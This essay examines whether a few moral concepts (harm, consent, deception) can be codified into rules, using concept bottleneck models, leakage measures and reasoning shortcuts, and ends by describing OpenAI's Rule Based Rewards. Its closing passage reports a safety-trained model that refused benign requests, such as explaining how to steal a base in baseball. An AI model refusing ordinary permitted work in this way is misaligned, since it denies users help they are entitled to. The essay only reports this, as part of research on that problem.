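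A decision list is a series of if-then statements that apply in order. A simple way to build one is to find the condition whose cases are most uniform, make it the first statement, set those cases aside and repeat. Here deception comes first, because people judged 187 of the 200 cases with deception wrong. Among the other 800 cases, consent does best, since 572 of the 600 cases with consent are permissible. That leaves 200 cases, and 117 of the 120 with harm are wrong. The list is:

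1. If there was deception, wrong.
2. Otherwise, if there was consent, permissible.
3. Otherwise, if there was harm, wrong.
4. Otherwise, permissible.

Developers can also read a logical formula off a small neural network. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, train a network to predict the answer from the concepts, with a penalty that pushes it to rely on only a few of them. For each concept j, they add up the sizes of the weights that lead from it into the network, then convert these totals into shares αⱼ that sum to 1. The penalty is proportional to the entropy of the shares,

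−Σ αⱼ log αⱼ,

which is zero when one concept has the whole share and highest when all the shares are equal. After training, they round every concept value and every output to "yes" or "no" and list which combinations led to which output. Each combination that led to "yes" becomes a string of conditions joined by "and", and "or" joins the strings together. For the medical cases, the five rows with the verdict "wrong" would give:

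(not H and not C and D) or (not H and C and D) or (H and not C and not D) or (H and not C and D) or (H and C and D).

Routine algebra shortens this to "D, or H and not C". When there are many concepts, Barbiero and colleagues start with the combinations that cover the most cases and stop when adding more no longer improves accuracy on separate cases.

The network can be much more accurate than a decision tree of comparable length. It identified bird species correctly 93.0% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the tree and 93.1% for an ordinary network. But the concepts in its formulas depended heavily on the training data. Barbiero and colleagues repeated each experiment on five different splits of the data and scored how consistently the same concepts appeared. The formulas for predicting whether intensive-care patients would recover scored 29%, while decision trees scored 40% and Bayesian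 rule lists, a statistical kind of decision list, scored 30%. If a moral rule relied on consent in one run and on coercion in the next, with equal accuracy, a developer could hardly present either version as the principle behind the verdicts.

Even rules that give identical verdicts can mean different things. In the weighted sum, consent always counts towards "permissible", including in the vitamin case, where deception outweighs it. In the decision list, consent makes no difference once there is deception. The weighted sum fits Ross's view that an outweighed duty stays in force, while a holist could say, in line with the decision list, that deception stops consent from counting at all. The verdicts alone cannot show which reading is right. People judged 95% of the harmless deceptions wrong when there was no consent and 85% when there was, which hints that consent still counts. With only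 100 such cases, though, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

### What the other 68 cases need

The rule permits 52 acts that people judged wrong and forbids 16 that they judged permissible. These 68 exceptions may have little in common.

Some exceptions may be noise. The person judging may have misread a case or been inconsistent, and a rule that matched those verdicts would be worse. *Measuring What Matters* uses invented robots, labelled by a made-up formula plus some randomness, so it can calculate that someone who knew every feature would be right 99% of the time. Nobody has such a formula for wrongness, so other people have to judge the exceptions again. Real verdicts are probably noisier than these invented ones, given how little the annotators in *Moral Safety in LLMs* agreed about which action was preferable.

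Errors in detecting concepts also produce exceptions. A detector that was wrong about consent 6% of the time would move about 7 of the 120 cases of harm without consent into the row for people who agreed, where nearly all of them would become new exceptions. Fixing these requires a better detector rather than a longer rule. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) describes a way to allow for such errors when choosing among rules. The method estimates from test cases how often each prediction is wrong, then selects the rule that best fits the predictions given those error rates. However, a two-concept rule and a four-concept rule are scored on different sets of predictions, so their scores are not probabilities based on the same evidence.

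Yes-or-no values also hide differences of degree. A headache and a permanent loss of sight both count as harm. Some of the 20 wrong acts in the row for people harmed with their consent may involve severe injuries in studies that could never have taught anyone much.

The list of concepts may also be too short. Of the 80 cases without harm, consent or deception, people judged 24 to be wrong. This row would include both the laboratory that counts blood types in anonymous samples and a researcher who reads a celebrity's medical file out of curiosity. A fourth concept, privacy, would separate them. Similarly, the three permissible cases of harm without consent might be emergencies in which doctors tried a painful method of resuscitation on unconscious patients.

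A developer can investigate by showing several new judges pairs of cases from the same row that received opposite verdicts. If the judges reverse one of the verdicts, it was probably noise. If they name a difference, such as privacy, and other people can use it to sort fresh cases, a concept was missing. McDowell's view would gain support if the judges agreed about the verdicts but could not name any difference that still worked on the next pair. (A model that beat 93.2% using scores for the same three concepts would not settle this, because its scores must carry more than whether each concept applies.)

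### How holism would show in the data

Holism about reasons implies that the effect of one concept can depend on the others. Statisticians call this an interaction. For a given combination of harm and consent, the effect of deception is the share of cases judged wrong with deception minus the share judged wrong without it.

| Context | Wrong without deception | Wrong with deception | Effect in percentage points |
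|---|---|---|---|
| No harm, no consent | 30% | 95% | +65 |
| No harm, consent | 2% | 85% | +83 |
| Harm, no consent | 97.5% | 100% | +2.5 |
| Harm, consent | 10% | 95% | +85 |

The effect of deception varies a great deal but never changes sign. Harm also makes "wrong" judgments more common in every context, and consent makes them less common. The small effect in the third row is poor evidence for holism. If people already judge 97.5% of such acts wrong, deception can add at most 2.5 points, however strong a reason it is. A change of sign would be stronger evidence because it would be harder to explain in other ways.

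Philosophers make the same kind of comparison when they change one feature of a thought experiment and keep the rest fixed. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) warned against assuming that a feature that makes a difference in one pair of cases makes the same difference everywhere.

The lack of a sign change in this table does not refute holism. Holists claim only that any reason could count differently in some possible case, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a feature might still count the same way in every actual case. Each row is also an average, which can hide a reversal.

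Suppose that in 20 of the harmless cases with consent, the volunteers had agreed to let the researcher mislead them about which pills were dummies, because the study was about the effects of expectation. In ten of these cases the researcher misled them as agreed. In the other ten the researcher told them the truth, which ruined the study and wasted the volunteers' time.

| Harmless cases with consent | Judged wrong without deception | Judged wrong with deception |
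|---|---|---|
| Volunteers agreed to be misled | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No such agreement | 2 of 390 | 50 of 50 |

The totals are still 8 of 400 and 51 of 60, but deception now counts heavily against an act when there was no agreement and in favour of it when there was one. The main table shows only an average effect of +83 points.

Studies that report averages have the same limitation. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small network on Moral Machine dilemmas, and it predicted 77% of choices. They estimated that adding a pregnant woman to a group raised the network's preference for that group by 12 percentage points on average, and adding a criminal lowered it by 10. These figures don't show whether a character who usually counts in a group's favour sometimes counts against it.

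A weighted sum cannot express the reversal at all. Let A be 1 if the volunteers agreed to be misled, and let the verdict be "wrong" whenever b + aA + dD is above zero. To match the majority in the four groups of harmless cases with consent, the numbers would have to satisfy:

- b ≤ 0 (no agreement, no deception: permissible)
- b + d > 0 (deception without agreement: wrong)
- b + a > 0 (agreement without deception: wrong)
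- b + a + d ≤ 0 (both: permissible)

Adding the two conditions for "wrong" gives 2b + a + d > 0, while adding the two for "permissible" gives 2b + a + d ≤ 0. These cannot both be true. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* uses a similar proof against the idea that people ought to act on the weighted sum of their reasons. In one example, a bomb goes off only if two switches are in opposite positions. Both are up, and two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip one. We should panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards.

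Defenders of weighing can reply that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, not that a villain is getting past the guards. In the medical cases, they could replace deception and the agreement with a single concept, treating volunteers differently from how they had agreed to be treated. That would always count against an act, so the sign change would disappear, but the detector would then have to determine what the volunteers had agreed to. They could also keep weighing reasons but let a reason's weight depend on the context, an option Tucker (2022) defends in *A Holist Balance Scale*.

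Decision lists and logical formulas can express any pattern of "yes" and "no", including this one. So whether a developer sees a reversal depends partly on the form of the rule. Someone who fits only a weighted sum will get one weight for deception, with one sign, even if the cases contain a reversal.

### Why one more clause convinces nobody

The natural way to repair the rule is to add a clause, giving "Wrong if D, unless the volunteers agreed to be misled, or if H and not C", which agrees with 940 of the 1,000 verdicts. Adding a clause that makes it wrong to tell the truth to volunteers who had agreed to be misled raises the agreement to 942.

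A developer can keep adding clauses as long as each remaining exception differs in some recorded respect from the cases around it. If the verdicts on the exception and on those cases are all correct, supervenience guarantees a difference to record. At worst, 68 clauses that each pick out a single case would make the original rule fit all 1,000 cases.

Such a rule should not trouble particularists, because it is close to a table that stores every verdict, mistakes included, and McDowell's claim was about cases that have not come up yet. Dancy holds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a perfect moral judge would need far more than a grasp of principles and the ability to apply them. A clause added after seeing the right answer even seems to support Dancy's view, because its writer recognised the exception before any rule covered it.

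Generalists can also use an argument that Selim Berker made in 2007. Many particularists say that reasons count for or against an act but deny that any finite formula takes us from the reasons to the verdict. Berker argued that this leaves "counting in favour" without a clear meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If particularists instead accept a finite formula, they are committed to many exceptionless principles. Within a fitted rule, deception counts against an act in the sense that changing D from "no" to "yes" moves the verdict towards "wrong", but a particularist has to explain "counting against" in some other way.

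Tracking how the number of clauses grows would give better evidence. A developer could fit the rule to 1,000 cases, apply it unchanged to 1,000 new ones, have several people check the exceptions, add clauses for the genuine ones and repeat. It would count in favour of codification if genuine exceptions became rare, and in favour of McDowell if each new batch brought as many as the last. Agrawal and colleagues needed only four rounds of additions to match a neural network on the Moral Machine, but those dilemmas all came from the same short list of characters, lanes and signals, whereas hospitals keep facing situations that nobody has listed.

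### Rules fitted to real judgments

Studies have mostly tried to predict what people will say about an act, which is easier to check than whether the act is wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) tests rules on hard cases, where people may think it acceptable to break one. It uses 148 existing scenarios about jumping a queue, damaging someone's property and cannonballing into a pool. In one, a summer camp has banned cannonballs so that splashes don't ruin the children's art, and a child jumps in to escape a bee.

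Kwon and colleagues compared three pipelines, all of which used an early version of GPT-4 to assess the features of each scenario. In the first, GPT-4 also chose the features, and a linear regression combined them. The second also used a linear regression, but took its features from earlier psychological studies. The third put those same features into the psychologists' own models where such models existed. For comparison, they also gave the psychologists' models people's assessments of the features, and they asked GPT-4 for its verdicts directly.

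| Features chosen by | Features read by | Combined by | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | regression | 83.6 |
| psychologists | GPT-4 | regression | 84.3 |
| psychologists | GPT-4 | theory-driven models | 84.3 |
| psychologists | people | theory-driven models | 88.3 |
| (none) | (none) | GPT-4's direct verdict | 83.2 |

Using features improved on GPT-4's direct verdicts by only about one point, and rewording the direct question made more difference than that. The features helped much more in predicting what share of people would approve, where the average error fell from 0.29 to about 0.10.

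Many of the features were natural ones. In the property scenarios, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's house, for instance by breaking its windows. The model predicts the share of people who find this acceptable as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × comp))),

where "offer" is what the stranger pays, "comp" is the cost of undoing the damage, and γ and β are fitted numbers. Anyone can estimate both amounts without a view on whether Hank acts wrongly. This is a small success for natural-moral rules, but it covers one type of story. Kwon and colleagues say that most moral situations have no theory-driven model yet, and that it is an open question how to choose the right model for a new case automatically. Until someone answers it, a person has to decide which features matter before any of the formulas apply.

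Their results also show that a more accurate detector can give worse predictions. GPT-4 estimated repair costs accurately, while people often overestimated them. In a second experiment, about a powerful fishing hook that would wipe out the fish if too many people used it, GPT-4's estimates of the consequences matched the experimenters' calculations exactly, while people's estimates became more pessimistic as the number of users approached the danger point. Yet the model's average error was 0.06 with people's estimates and 0.13 with GPT-4's. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people somehow transform or bias the features. One possibility, which these experiments do not test, is that people who already disapprove of an act see its consequences as worse, so even an estimate in dollars could partly reflect their moral judgment.

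The theory-driven model for queue-jumping came from a separate study, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022). It asked people about 25 scenarios at a deli, a bathroom and an airport, and kept the answers of 301 who passed an attention check. Approval varied by degrees from scenario to scenario instead of splitting into "yes" and "no". The answers therefore don't fit the tempting rule that people may jump the queue only if they don't want the main service it provides, which would allow a customer to ask for a clean spoon but not to buy a soda. Awad and colleagues also concede that "main service" is open to interpretation, since it might mean buying something or getting anything at all from the cashier. Consent is open to interpretation in the same way in the medical cases.

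Their alternative is the SEP-net, short for scenario, evaluation and preference. Scenario variables record the place and the reason for jumping the queue. Evaluation variables record how much better or worse off various people would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. The preference variable is whether to allow it. In a short paper with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that one version predicted individual answers with 78.7% accuracy, equal to XGBoost, a strong standard method, and better than a random forest's 76.5%. So putting readable evaluations between the scenario and the preference did not reduce accuracy here. However, the evaluations came from participants, who had to judge for themselves how bad it would be if everybody jumped the queue.

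COMETH, the system that predicts whether people will blame or support an act, finds its features automatically. Morlat and colleagues first group scenarios about the same act by how many people chose "blame", "neutral" and "support". A language model then reads the groups and proposes five features that distinguish each one. The euthanasia feature "explicit consent only" came from this step.

COMETH's headline result is a doubling of agreement with the majority, but the gain was smaller for Qwen 80B, the only one of the three models that always answered in the requested format. That model agreed with the majority 44% to 46% of the time when asked directly and 57% to 63% of the time with COMETH. The ranges across different prompts show that the benefit also depended on the act.

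| Act | Qwen 80B asked directly | Qwen 80B with COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 10% to 24% | 62% to 76% |
| Killing to protect someone | 54% | 90% to 92% |
| Stealing | 30% to 36% | 76% to 82% |
| Illegal protest | 58% to 68% | 52% to 56% |
| Lying to support someone | 56% to 60% | 30% to 40% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 42% to 46% | 26% to 36% |

The features made the predictions worse for both kinds of lying, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use deception in a rule.

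Morlat and colleagues trace most of the variation between runs to the quality of the extracted features. Agreement reached 90% for euthanasia and 94% for illegal protest when they used features they had assigned by hand while writing the scenarios, but it was still only 20% for self-interested lies. Better features help with some acts, but for lies even the hand-assigned features did not include what the participants were responding to.

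Morlat and colleagues call their features non-evaluative. Their prompts forbid moral terms such as "justified" and "unfair", and mostly ask for things an observer could see, such as people, places and tools. "Bicycle for transport" fits that description. "Consent expressed by the victim" does too if it only means that the person said yes, although "victim" already suggests a wrong. "Urgent need" is less clear. The language model found it both in a father who steals food for his starving children and in a soldier who takes enemy rations for his platoon, and someone has to decide how hungry the platoon must be for its need to be urgent. Another feature is that the agent "had no alternative". A father can nearly always beg, or let his children go hungry, so this can only mean that he had no acceptable alternative, and whoever decides what was acceptable has largely decided whether he was wrong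 to steal.

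## Testing whether a concept score hides part of the verdict

No rule over yes-or-no values for harm, consent and deception can match more than 932 of the 1,000 invented verdicts. Suppose a developer trains a model on the same cases and it matches 980. Its only named concepts are still those three, and it records harm and deception as "yes" or "no", but it gives consent a score between 0 and 1. The consent detector is accurate in that its score is above 0.5 whenever the careful reader recorded consent and below 0.5 otherwise.

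The 48 extra verdicts must therefore come from differences between scores on the same side of 0.5. In the 800 cases without deception, the scores fall into four groups:

| Consent score | What the cases have in common | Cases | Judged wrong | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.95 | People agreed freely | 578 | 6 | permissible |
| about 0.6 | People agreed under pressure | 22 | 22 | wrong |
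| about 0.3 | People did not agree, but would have if asked | 60 | 1 | permissible |
| about 0.05 | People did not agree and would have objected | 140 | 140 | wrong |

(In the 200 cases with deception, the score is 0.05 or 0.95 and the verdict is always "wrong".)

The poor patient who signed an hour before surgery gets a consent score of 0.6, and the model classifies her trial as wrong. The score labelled "consent" includes a judgment about pressure. It can't be measuring degrees of consent, because the verdict switches back and forth as the score falls. Harm is now redundant, since deception and the consent score are enough to produce all 980 verdicts. Someone who read "harm: yes, consent: 0.6, verdict: wrong" couldn't tell that the consent score included pressure or that harm was redundant.

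### How training produces such scores

Leakage of this kind is a natural result of training the detector and the rule together. Joint training minimises verdict errors plus λ times concept errors, and shading a score can reduce the first term more than it increases the second. With the usual logarithmic penalty, a consenting patient adds −ln(0.95) ≈ 0.05 to the concept errors at a score of 0.95 and −ln(0.6) ≈ 0.51 at 0.6. Twenty of the pressured patients also came to harm, and lowering their scores adds about 9λ to the total. If all 200 cases of harm with consent and no deception had the same score, the rule could at best give each a 10% chance of "wrong", for a total verdict penalty of about 65. Separating the 20 from the other 180 removes nearly all of that penalty, so it lowers the total whenever λ is below about 7.

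A higher λ may only make the shading subtler. Scores of 0.94 and 0.95 receive almost the same penalty, and a flexible enough rule can still give them different verdicts.

Training the detector first does not prevent leakage either. A pressured patient's consent is harder to classify, so the detector might well give her a lower score, and a rule trained on those scores can learn to use the difference. One check is to count how many of the cases scored 0.6 lack consent. If the score reflected real uncertainty, about 40% of them should, but here none do.

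A language model that scores consent from a written definition has never been trained on the developer's verdicts, which removes one source of leakage. But Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, warn that concept scores from ready-made models can also carry extra information about the answer. They are writing about image models, though a language model might also score consent lower when it would rate the act as objectionable.

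### Surplus accuracy, rounding and corrections

The simplest warning sign is a model that does better than its concepts allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure this as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy with the true concepts, 0).

For the medical cases, Λ = 0.980 − 0.932 = 0.048.

Kalampalikis and colleagues sorted pictures of clothing into ten types using eight broad categories, such as "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so a predictor given the true categories got only 60% right. An ordinary concept bottleneck model got 91%, but its accuracy fell to 60% as they corrected its categories one by one. To remove the accuracy beyond what the categories can support, they let each category influence only the types of clothing it is relevant to, which brought accuracy down to 57%.

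A surplus should be measured on new cases, because a model that has memorised its training cases would also show one. A surplus of zero does not prove that nothing leaked, since a model could get part of its accuracy from shaded scores and still agree with only 920 verdicts.

Rounding the scores can show whether a surplus comes from their intermediate values. If the developer turns every consent score into "yes" or "no" and fits the best rule again, agreement drops to 932, so the whole surplus came from those values. But rounding can miss leakage that takes the form of errors. Suppose a jointly trained detector outputs "no consent" for the 20 pressured patients who came to harm. It is still right about consent in 98% of cases, and the original rule now agrees with 952 verdicts. Rounding changes nothing because the outputs are already "yes" or "no", but the surplus of 0.020 still reveals the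 leakage. Makonnen and colleagues also note that earlier work found leakage with yes-or-no values, though it was weaker.

Intervening sets each consent score to its true value, 1 or 0. The rule in the 980-case model treats 1 like 0.95 and 0 like 0.05, so it permits everything people agreed to without being deceived and condemns everything they did not agree to, including the blood-type counts on anonymous samples. Agreement falls from 980 to 900 cases, 32 below the ceiling, because the rule had stopped using harm and still ignores it when the intervention removes the extra information from the consent scores.

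The same thing happens in a single case. A supervisor finds the poor patient's signed consent form and corrects her consent score from 0.6 to 1. The verdict changes from "wrong" to "permissible", so an accurate correction has moved the model away from people's judgment. Similarly, Koh and colleagues found that using true concept values made their x-ray predictions slightly worse.

Parisini and colleagues turn this into a score. They train the same kind of rule on the true concepts, then subtract the original rule's accuracy on those concepts from the new rule's accuracy. Here the score is 0.932 − 0.900 = 0.032. They treat a bad score as certain evidence of leakage, but a good score as only weak evidence that there is none.

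### Measuring leakage in bits

More sensitive measures come from information theory. The entropy of the verdict, Ent(y), measures how uncertain the verdict is before we know anything about the case (the usual symbol is H, which here already means harm). The mutual information I(a; y) measures how much of that uncertainty knowing a removes. In the collection, 356 verdicts are "wrong" and 644 are "permissible", so Ent(y) is about 0.94 bits.

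Task leakage occurs when a concept's score says more about the verdict than the true concept does. Parisini and colleagues measure it for concept i, with true value cᵢ and score ĉᵢ, as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / Ent(y)).

Knowing whether there was really consent removes 28% of the uncertainty about the verdict. Knowing the graded consent score removes 55%, so the task leakage for consent is the difference, 0.27.

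Inter-concept leakage occurs when the scores for two concepts say more about each other than the true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(Ent(ĉᵢ) Ent(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(Ent(cᵢ) Ent(cⱼ))).

For consent and harm it is about 0.08. Among people who did not agree and were not deceived, 117 of the 140 with a consent score of 0.05 were harmed, compared with 3 of the 60 with a score of 0.3. The consent score has come to partly measure harm, which is why the rule did not need a separate harm score.

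Ordinary accuracy figures can miss this leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models, identical except for λ (0.1 and 0.01), on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both models identified every concept and every final answer correctly. When the true concepts replaced the models' own scores, the model with λ = 0.1 stayed perfect, while the accuracy of the one with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33%. Both leakage measures identified the λ = 0.01 model as the one with leakage.

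They then trained models on eight datasets. Six were versions of three synthetic datasets, and the other two covered birds and skin lesions. They compared each model's leakage with how much intervention hurt its performance. The correlation for task leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant every time. The correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 for inter-concept leakage and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure.

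Parisini and colleagues also found that removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. That is not on the list, so the model may encode it in the score for another concept, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. Pressure is missing from the medical list in the same way.

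Using a weighted sum for a task that no weighted sum can fit increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. A developer who chooses a weighted sum for readability may therefore end up with less readable concepts. For example, joint training could get around the limits of a weighted sum by lowering the deception score whenever volunteers had agreed to be misled. Giving the concepts more weight in training generally reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high weights made some models fail at the main task.

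Makonnen and colleagues use a measure that takes all the true concepts into account at once:

I(y; ĉ | c) = Ent(y | c) − Ent(y | ĉ, c).

The first term is the uncertainty left when someone knows all the true concepts, and the second is the uncertainty left when they also know the scores. For the medical cases these are 0.30 and 0.11 bits, so the leakage is 0.19 bits. The task leakage for consent, converted to bits, is higher at 0.25. The consent score partly reveals whether there was harm, but the measure from Makonnen and colleagues doesn't count that information because harm is already on the list of concepts.

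With only three concepts, a table is enough to calculate these quantities. With many concepts, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the scores, then compare their errors. They tested this method on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts, setting the amount of extra information in the scores to 30 different levels and averaging five runs at each. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly every setting, and were steadiest with XGBoost. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, so small estimates from small datasets are unreliable.

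A model can have low leakage without using its concepts. When *Measuring What Matters* applied the measures from Parisini and colleagues to four designs, one scored almost zero (0.0017 for task leakage, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the others). That design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so it doesn't need extra information in its concept scores.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test that doesn't require calculating entropies. The developer shuffles the concept labels among the cases, so that each case gets another case's labels, and retrains the model. Because the labels no longer describe their cases, a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. For the medical cases, chance is 64.4%, the accuracy of always answering "permissible", and any higher accuracy would mean leakage.

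### Right verdicts from wrong concepts

A system can reach the right verdicts by following the stated rule even though its detectors have learned the wrong concepts. This is called a reasoning shortcut, and it can happen when developers supply the rule and the verdicts but no concept labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its red-light detector might also respond to pedestrians, and the car would still stop whenever it should. But if a new rule let the car pass red lights in an emergency when no pedestrians were present, the car could hit a pedestrian it had classed as a red light.

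The three-concept rule also has a shortcut. Suppose the detector named "harm" responds to a lack of consent, and the detector named "consent" responds to a lack of harm. "Harm and not consent" then means "no consent and harm", which is the same condition, so in all eight combinations of the three concepts, the rule gives the same verdict as it would with correct detectors.

| Case | True harm, consent | Reported harm, consent | Verdict either way |
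|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers knowingly take a drug that causes nausea | yes, yes | no, no | permissible |
| A doctor draws spinal fluid without asking | yes, no | yes, no | wrong |
| A laboratory counts blood types in anonymous samples | no, no | yes, yes | permissible |
| Volunteers take a drug they think is a vitamin | no, yes | no, yes | wrong |

The model agrees with 932 verdicts, so its surplus accuracy is zero. The mistake appears only when someone reads or reuses the concepts. If the hospital compensated everyone its system lists as harmed, it would pay the blood donors and leave out the volunteers who were sick. Correcting one value can also make a verdict incorrect. If a supervisor changes "harm" to "yes" in the nausea case but leaves "consent" at "no", the verdict becomes "wrong".

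*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rule, like the one between "harm" and "not consent" here. Many more shortcuts are possible when the model also has to learn the rule. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models that classify the sum of two handwritten digits as odd or even. With digits only up to 4, they counted 64 shortcuts when the rule was fixed in advance and about 100,000 when it was learned as well. With all ten digits, the models they tested had F-scores between 0.90 and 0.99 for the answer but below 0.5 for the digits, probably because telling odd digits from even ones is enough to get the answer.

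Concept labels help but may not be enough. In another test, Bortolotti and colleagues left every pair with an even first digit and an odd second digit out of training, then tested a concept bottleneck model on those pairs. Its F-score was 0.01 without concept labels and only 0.40 with a label for every digit, because the detectors were right but the rule still relied on patterns peculiar to the training pairs. Also training the rule directly on the true digits raised the score to 0.97. A developer with excellent labels for harm, consent and deception could have the same problem if every deceptive study in the collection also lacked consent. The rule might then rely on either concept, which would matter for a study whose participants had agreed to take part but were deceived.

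### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that most researchers are wrong to treat leakage as a fault to remove, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Labelling is expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Lists written by AI models don't solve the problem, since concept models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

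If the list of concepts is incomplete, the raw case contains information about the answer that the true concepts lack, and a model restricted to those concepts can't use it. User studies suggest that people value accuracy above interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that developers must either let the missing information into the model or accept that concept models are unsuitable for most real tasks.

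The proposal is to allow extra information, R, under two conditions. Sufficiency requires R to contain everything in the case that is relevant to the answer but missing from the true concepts. Localisation requires a concept's contribution to the answer to stay in the part of the model that changes when someone corrects that concept. For the medical cases, this could mean keeping consent as a plain "yes" or "no" and adding a few unnamed numbers for pressure and anything else that matters. To encourage this division, Espinosa Zarlenga penalises the model during training for wrong answers it gives after all the concepts have been set to their true values.

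In one experiment, a model had to identify 200 bird species from 22 concepts, far fewer than the task needs. With 500 unnamed numbers added and the new penalty, it was right 73.3% of the time, against 47.6% for a model without leakage. It recognised the concepts about as well as that model did and benefited more from corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga also answers the objection that leakage makes models uninterpretable. The objection is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of interpretability, but the leaky model did well on the usual proxies. For each species, an average of about 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs were also among the top five of the model without leakage, compared with only 2.0 without the new penalty. Two models without leakage that started from different random numbers shared about 4.5. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage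 also gives only a partial account of the answer, so the leaky model explains as much and is right more often.

The argument is convincing for a birdwatcher, who mainly wants the right species, but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a few rules capture moral judgment. The unnamed numbers raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, but nobody can state what information they added. By the same reasoning, the three-concept rule should be judged on the figure of 932, whatever a leaky model achieves. Separating the extra information at least shows how much it contributes. Kalampalikis and colleagues did this for the clothing pictures with a separate channel, which they switched off at random during training so that the model would rely on the concepts where it could. Accuracy was 92% with the channel and 57% for a version without it.

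Leakage can also show which concept is missing. If a developer reads the 22 cases with scores near 0.6 and notices the pressure, they can add "pressure" to the list as an explicit concept. The rule "Wrong if D, or if there was pressure, or if H and not C" matches 954 verdicts, and people can then argue about what counts as pressure.

A later paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), weakens the case. It proves that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions and still do much worse when someone corrects a concept. Training may have fitted the rule to particular combinations of a mistaken concept value and the extra information, and a correction produces a combination that did not occur in training.

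People rarely correct every concept, so Verghese and colleagues tested what happens when only some have been corrected. They trained bird classifiers on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 reduced the error on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty on any single correction that increases the error reduced this to 51.4% and made the error at the worst points much lower, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even so, a supervisor who corrects only "consent" can't be sure of improving the verdict.

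### What the labels already contain

All these tests compare a detector's output with concept labels, so they take the labels for granted. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues describe a concept as an agreed link between a symbol, such as a word, and the examples it applies to. If people made moral judgments when they decided which examples count as "consent", a detector that learns the concept perfectly will reproduce those judgments.

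When the detector reports "no consent" for the 20 harmed patients who agreed under pressure, the rule agrees with 952 verdicts, and the surplus of 0.020 reveals the leakage. If the annotators had also recorded "no consent" for these patients, because they thought it unfair to hold them to their signatures, the detector's outputs and the rule's verdicts would be the same. But the best possible agreement with the labels would also be 952, so the surplus would be zero. The scores would contain no more information about the verdict than the labels do, and replacing one with the other would change nothing. To find the judgment about fairness, a developer would have to ask the annotators which facts decided their answers.

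## Rules over judged concepts in AI training and in law

Both AI companies and lawyers use rules stated over concepts that somebody has to judge. AI companies use them to decide which responses a chatbot should learn to give, and lawyers used them in arguments long before there were computers. Both fields offer evidence about how much the rules determine a decision and how much it depends on whoever applies the concepts.

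### Rule Based Rewards

Late in its training, a chatbot writes responses, a reward model scores them, and the chatbot learns to write responses that score higher. The reward model is usually a network trained on people's comparisons of responses. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain why OpenAI wanted more explicit criteria for safety. Annotators with loose instructions fell back on their own preferences. When users mentioned self-harm, for example, some favoured responses with an American suicide hotline number, which is no help to users elsewhere. Broad written principles, such as "choose the response that is less harmful", leave a language model to decide what is harmful.

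OpenAI's method breaks a safety policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response. One is that the response contains a short apology. Another is that it is "judgmental", meaning that it criticises the user's request or values. A language model called the grader reads the request and the response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules rank responses by which combination of propositions is true of them. If the chatbot should refuse, the ideal response apologises briefly and says that it can't help. A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a response with disallowed content ranks lowest.

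The total reward is a weighted sum:

R = R₀ + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R₀ is the ordinary reward model's score for helpfulness, φᵢ is the grader's probability for proposition i, and wᵢ is a weight. (A few of the φ's combine several propositions, such as the probability that the response is ideal.) OpenAI fitted the weights so that the total reward would put machine-written example responses in the order the rules require, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

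In a human evaluation, the model trained with this method avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and answered 97% of the requests that deserved an answer. A model trained on human safety labels avoided unsafe content every time but answered only 85% of those requests. For example, it refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball.

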